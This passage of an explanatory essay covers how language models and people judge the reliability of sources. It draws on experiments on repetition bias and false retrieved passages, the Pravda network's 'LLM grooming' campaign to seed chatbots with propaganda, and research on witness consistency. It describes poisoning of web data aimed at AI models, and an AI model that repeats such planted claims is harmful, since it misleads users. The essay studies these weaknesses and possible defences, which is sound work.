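|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 points | Social media |
| One table that named both users | 6.2 points | Government |
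| The same table twice, from one user | 30.0 points | Social media |

The first two rows contain the same evidence, since two users agree in both. The third contains less, because one user repeating himself adds nothing. A model that weighed evidence would treat the first two rows alike and ignore the repetition in the third, but these models did nearly the opposite. Their apparent preference for the majority came mostly from seeing the same text twice, similar to how repetition makes a statement seem truer to people.

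Instructing the model to assess the sources and disregard repetition helped, but in most cases it didn't restore the original ranking. Training worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2 when government sources were pitted against social media. The training examples had used only newspapers and private individuals as sources, so the training generalized to new types of source.

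Asking a model which sources it trusts is a poor substitute for testing which ones it favours. Schuster and colleagues did both in 195 comparisons, and in 38 of them the model's stated preference was significantly opposed to its behaviour.

The researchers acknowledge that their experiment is artificial. The models had to pick an answer without reasoning first, and the claims were all equally plausible, unlike real claims. When the researchers added "Can't be answered" as an option, most models still rarely chose it, though it was the right answer whenever the tables had no sources. Larger commercial models that reason before answering may do better, but the study didn't include any.

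### False passages against a model's knowledge

Tests that use invented facts can't show whether a false document overrides what a model learned in training. Wan and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models mostly accepted retrieved text that conflicted with their training. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) measured the effect on accuracy in two OpenAI models. The models answered science and trivia questions with no evidence, with a true passage, with a version in which every sentence conflicted with the true passage, and with the true passage plus sentences that contradicted it.

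| Passage supplied | GPT-3.5, science | GPT-3.5, trivia | GPT-4o, science | GPT-4o, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 85% | 73% | 94% |
| True | 84% | 88% | 92% | 96% |
| False throughout | 57% | 70% | 68% | 86% |
| True, with contradictions added | 85% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| About something else | 53% | 70% | 70% | 94% |

The false passage lowered accuracy in every column, but an irrelevant passage also lowered it in most of them. GPT-3.5 did no worse with false evidence than with irrelevant evidence, so its losses may be due more to confusion than to accepting the false claims. GPT-4o's trivia answers are the clearest case of a false passage overriding a model's knowledge. An irrelevant passage barely lowered its score, while the false one reduced its correct answers from 188 to 172 out of 200.

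The passage that contradicted itself barely reduced accuracy, probably because the models could recognise the true sentences. It had little effect on confidence either. On the science questions, GPT-4o stated an average confidence of 98.6% with the true passage and 97.7% with the contradictory one. A reader who didn't know the answer would have good reason to be less sure after reading that animal cells get their energy from mitochondria and then that they get it from chloroplasts. Both models are now old, but for them, contradiction in a document was a weak trust signal.

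### One story on 150 websites

The Pravda network, a group of websites unconnected with the newspaper Pravda, is a real-world example of coordinated repetition. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes about 150 sites that publish only material copied from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. About 40 of them are in Russian and have domain names that refer to regions of Ukraine. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* calls the network's sites only "seemingly independent".

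The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, its researchers call this practice LLM grooming, which means filling the web with a story so that language models will repeat it. The network is designed to repeat the same claims across dozens of languages and regions, which makes them look widespread, according to a copy in the AI Incident Database of an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation.

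Checking each page in a network of copied pages for contradictions would find little wrong. Comparing the pages with each other would make things worse, because copies agree perfectly even though their agreement provides no more evidence than the first copy.

Measurements of the effect on chatbots differ widely. NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots in March 2025 on false claims from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of answers. An article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) summarises a later academic audit, in which researchers submitted 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives from Manchester and Bern to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. The article also describes an informal retest of two NewsGuard prompts, one about a supposed Ukrainian ban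 on Truth Social. ChatGPT and Copilot called both claims false and linked to fact-checkers.

The choice of questions probably explains part of the gap. Lawfare points to data voids, subjects on which few reliable pages exist. When hardly anyone else uses the terms of an invented story, a search returns mostly the pages that spread it. Once fact-checkers have written about the story, a search finds their articles too. A set of prompts with many obscure claims will therefore produce a higher rate than a set with well-known ones, and neither rate measures how often ordinary users get such answers. The danger also seems to come more from the lack of contradicting sources than from how convincing the repeated story is.

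### Honest witnesses who contradict themselves

The opposite mistake, distrusting a source because it contradicts itself, has a long history in court. John Henry Wigmore's treatise on evidence, a standard American work, holds that a witness's self-contradiction reveals "a defect either in the memory or in the honesty" of the witness. So lawyers search a witness's earlier statements for discrepancies and use them to discredit everything else the witness has said.

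Ronald Fisher, Neil Brewer and Gregory Mitchell tested this reasoning in a chapter of Bull, Valentine and Williamson's *Handbook of Psychology of Investigative Interviewing* (2009). They drew on 19 experiments in which volunteers watched a filmed or staged event, often a robbery, and usually answered questions about it on two occasions. The researchers knew what had happened, so they could score every statement for accuracy. One of these experiments, with 192 witnesses, had typical results.

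| Type of statement | Correct |
|---|---|
| Same answer both times | 95% |
| Given only the first time | 93% |
| Given only the second time | 87% |
| Contradictory answers | 49% |

A contradiction clearly makes the statement concerned less likely to be true. But if the 49% accuracy figure counts both versions, it is close to the maximum of 50%, since at most one of two contradictory answers can be right. Nearly every witness who said on one day that the robber had a beard, and on another that he was clean-shaven, would then have been right once.

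But contradictions only weakly predicted the accuracy of the rest of the testimony. The correlation between a witness's share of contradictions and her overall accuracy was generally between 0 and 0.35 in size, so contradictions generally accounted for no more than about 12% of the variation in accuracy. Fisher and colleagues also counted details that a witness remembered only in the second interview as inconsistencies. Among witnesses with 12 to 18 inconsistencies of either kind, 94% of consistent statements were accurate, compared with 96% among witnesses with no more than six.

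They explain this by saying that people process the parts of a complex event in memory more or less separately. For example, a witness may have had a poor view of the robber's face but a good view of his car. In an experiment with a bank robbery, accuracy about the offender's appearance didn't predict accuracy about his actions, the bystanders or the objects in the room.

A juror who prefers consistent witnesses may even end up preferring the less accurate ones. Witnesses questioned within half an hour were more accurate but less consistent than those questioned after two weeks. The form of the question was a much better guide to accuracy. When asked simply to describe the robber, witnesses were right 97% of the time after a few minutes and 94% after two weeks, compared with 70% and 54% when asked for particular details, such as the colour of his jacket.

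Contradictions may still say something about a witness's overall accuracy. They made up less than 1% of answers in the experiment with 192 witnesses, so they were unlikely to correlate strongly with anything. In *Beliefs and Data on the Relationship between Consistency and Accuracy* (1999), the number of contradictions did help predict overall accuracy. Fisher and colleagues also restrict their conclusion to witnesses who are trying to tell the truth. Liars might contradict themselves more, or less if they have rehearsed. It follows that jurors should doubt the contradictory statement but keep an open mind about the witness.

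### Discrepancies in refugees' accounts

People who decide asylum claims often have only the applicant's account to go on. According to *Untested assumptions*, looking for contradictions between interviews was the most common rule of thumb among members of the Swedish Migration Board. British guidelines at the turn of the century also allowed officials to count discrepancies against an applicant.

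In *Discrepancies in autobiographical memories*, Herlihy, Scragg and Turner (2002) tested the assumption on 39 refugees from Kosovo and Bosnia. All had permission to stay in Britain under a United Nations programme that hadn't required them to tell their stories, so they had no obvious reason to invent anything. Each described one traumatic and one ordinary event, answered 15 set questions about each, and answered the same questions again 3 to 32 weeks later.

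All 39 gave discrepant accounts. The average rate was 0.32, or about one discrepancy for every three pieces of information in the first interview, and individual rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.65. The count included new details as well as changed ones, so many of these discrepancies weren't strict contradictions. Some reflected a change of emphasis, as when one man first said that military police had slapped his group around and later said that the police had beaten them badly.

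For a decision-maker, the most important finding is that all 39 accounts contained a discrepancy. If every honest applicant's account contains one, finding a discrepancy can't lower the odds that an applicant is honest, however often liars produce them. The sample is small, but with 95% confidence the true rate among people like these is above about 93%. At that rate, finding a discrepancy would divide the odds of honesty by no more than 1.08, even if every fabricated account contained one. The number or kind of discrepancies might still be informative, but the study couldn't measure that because it had no comparison group of people known to be lying.

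Refugees' accounts also contained more discrepancies about details they considered peripheral than about the core of the event. Among refugees with severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress, the discrepancy rate rose with the time between interviews (a correlation of 0.70), but the others showed no such trend. Herlihy and colleagues hadn't predicted this, so it needs confirmation. If it holds, a rule against discrepancies is hardest on traumatised people whose cases take a long time, and it counts the effects of the delay against them.

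Large written sources pose the same problem. Semnani and colleagues found contradictions in English Wikipedia, so a rule that excludes any source containing a contradiction would exclude all of it. The same rule would not exclude a five-page website of made-up claims that are consistent with each other.

### When consistency becomes cheap

In the calculations so far, unreliable writers have left their contradictions in. But writers can run the same detectors as readers before they publish. Suppose, as before, that 10% of reliable texts and 30% of unreliable ones contain a contradiction, and that each of these texts contains only one. Suppose also that writers use a detector that finds 64% of contradictions, and make the conflicting statements it finds agree. The table shows what is left for a reader with a perfect detector.

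| Who removes contradictions | Reliable texts with one | Unreliable texts with one | Finding one divides the odds of reliability by | Finding none multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% | 30% | 3.00 | 1.29 |
| Everyone | 3.6% | 10.8% | 3.00 | 1.08 |
| Only unreliable writers | 10% | 10.8% | 1.08 | 1.01 |

If all writers remove the contradictions they detect, a contradiction is still a bad sign, but so few texts contain one that the reader seldom learns anything from checking. If only unreliable writers remove them, both likelihood ratios fall almost to 1 and the reader learns almost nothing from the check. If those writers had a slightly better detector, their texts would contain fewer contradictions than the reliable ones, and a contradiction would become a weak sign of reliability. A reader who used the same detector as the writer would do worse than the table suggests,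 because the remaining contradictions are the ones that detector missed.

Removing a contradiction doesn't necessarily make a text more accurate. The writer of account B could make the flood report consistent by changing the correct 240 to 210. An honest writer who notices the conflict has a reason to check the records, but a writer who made the account up has no records to check and can resolve the conflict however they like.

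However, language models still contradict themselves in long texts. *Lost in Stories* introduces ConStory-Bench, which has 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, checks the stories for inconsistencies and quotes the conflicting passages in pairs. Most of the inconsistencies it found were in facts and details, such as a patient whose name differs between the file and the identity card, or in the order of events.

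| Model | Average length in words | Errors found per story | Errors per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3,724 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Kimi K2 | 3,227 | 0.34 | 1.30 |
| LongAlign 13B | 1,624 | 0.20 | 3.66 |

An average of 0.09 errors per story means that at least 91% of GPT-5's stories contained none that the checker, o4-mini, could find. At the rates per page assumed earlier, 18% of reliable texts as long as these stories, about 20 pages, would contain a contradiction, as would 51% of unreliable ones. Even if o4-mini missed half of GPT-5's errors, the stories would contradict themselves no more often than the reliable texts. The reliable rate is an assumption, and fiction isn't the same as a false report, though both require the writer to keep invented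 details consistent. GPT-5 also wrote these stories without anyone asking it to correct them.

A reader still has a better chance of finding an error in a longer text, because the number of errors rose roughly in proportion to the number of words. If that continued up to a 100,000-word book, GPT-5 would make about one detectable error and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about five, though successors to these 2025 models may make fewer. A consistency check may therefore keep some value for very long, unedited texts, but a typical web page is far too short for it.

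### Looking outside the text

If the text no longer separates reliable from unreliable sources, models need other evidence, and the obvious place to start is provenance, or where a text comes from. Models already respond to provenance, but those in Schuster and colleagues' experiment deferred to agencies that don't exist, so a name helps only if something outside the model has confirmed it. A retrieval system could check that a page comes from the agency's own website before showing the model the agency's name. Even a confirmed name doesn't guarantee reliability. Schuster and colleagues point out that interest groups can capture institutions, and that an individual from a marginalised group is sometimes more credible than the official account.

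A track record measures reliability more directly than any feature of the writing. Someone who picks 20 of a source's past statements at random and finds all of them true can be 95% confident that more than 86% of its statements are true. Internal consistency can't support a conclusion like that. Checking statements is slow, though, and a new source has no record to check. The statements should also be about the subject in question, since a website can publish accurate weather forecasts for years and then publish lies about an election.

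Corroboration counts only if the sources are independent, and a program can't establish that by counting pages. Removing duplicates would have solved the problem in Schuster and colleagues' tables, but they warn that duplicates in a real collection are harder to identify, and that a system should consider who is repeating a claim before deleting them. Two newspapers that each telephoned the town hall in Eastmere might print nearly the same sentence, and a program that compared only the wording would discard one of them. It is better to trace each claim to its origin, which for the Pravda network would reduce 150 apparent sources to the few outlets they copy.

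Professional fact-checkers combine these checks by leaving the page to consult other sources. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford University watched ten historians, ten fact-checkers and 25 undergraduates evaluate unfamiliar websites. The historians and students tended to stay on the site, where a professional logo or a respectable domain name often misled them. The fact-checkers soon opened new tabs to find out what others said about the organisation behind the site. They reached better conclusions in less time by reading less of the site itself. The groups were small, but the historians struggled even though their profession trains them to evaluate documents.

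A chatbot with a search tool could work in the same way. None of the controlled experiments above tested this, because Wan and colleagues withheld the web addresses and Schuster and colleagues gave the models only two or three tables. ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two false claims with links to fact-checkers, which is encouraging but anecdotal. Leaving the page also helps only if the chatbot finds a better source elsewhere, and in a data void the next page may belong to the same network.

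In the constitution it released in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to use judgement about search results and documents and to be sceptical of unreliable websites. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells models to treat instructions inside retrieved text as information without authority. OpenAI's rule protects a model from obeying a web page but not from believing it, because a false report about a dam at Eastmere needn't contain any instructions. Anthropic's rule does concern belief, but it assumes that the model can tell which websites are unreliable.
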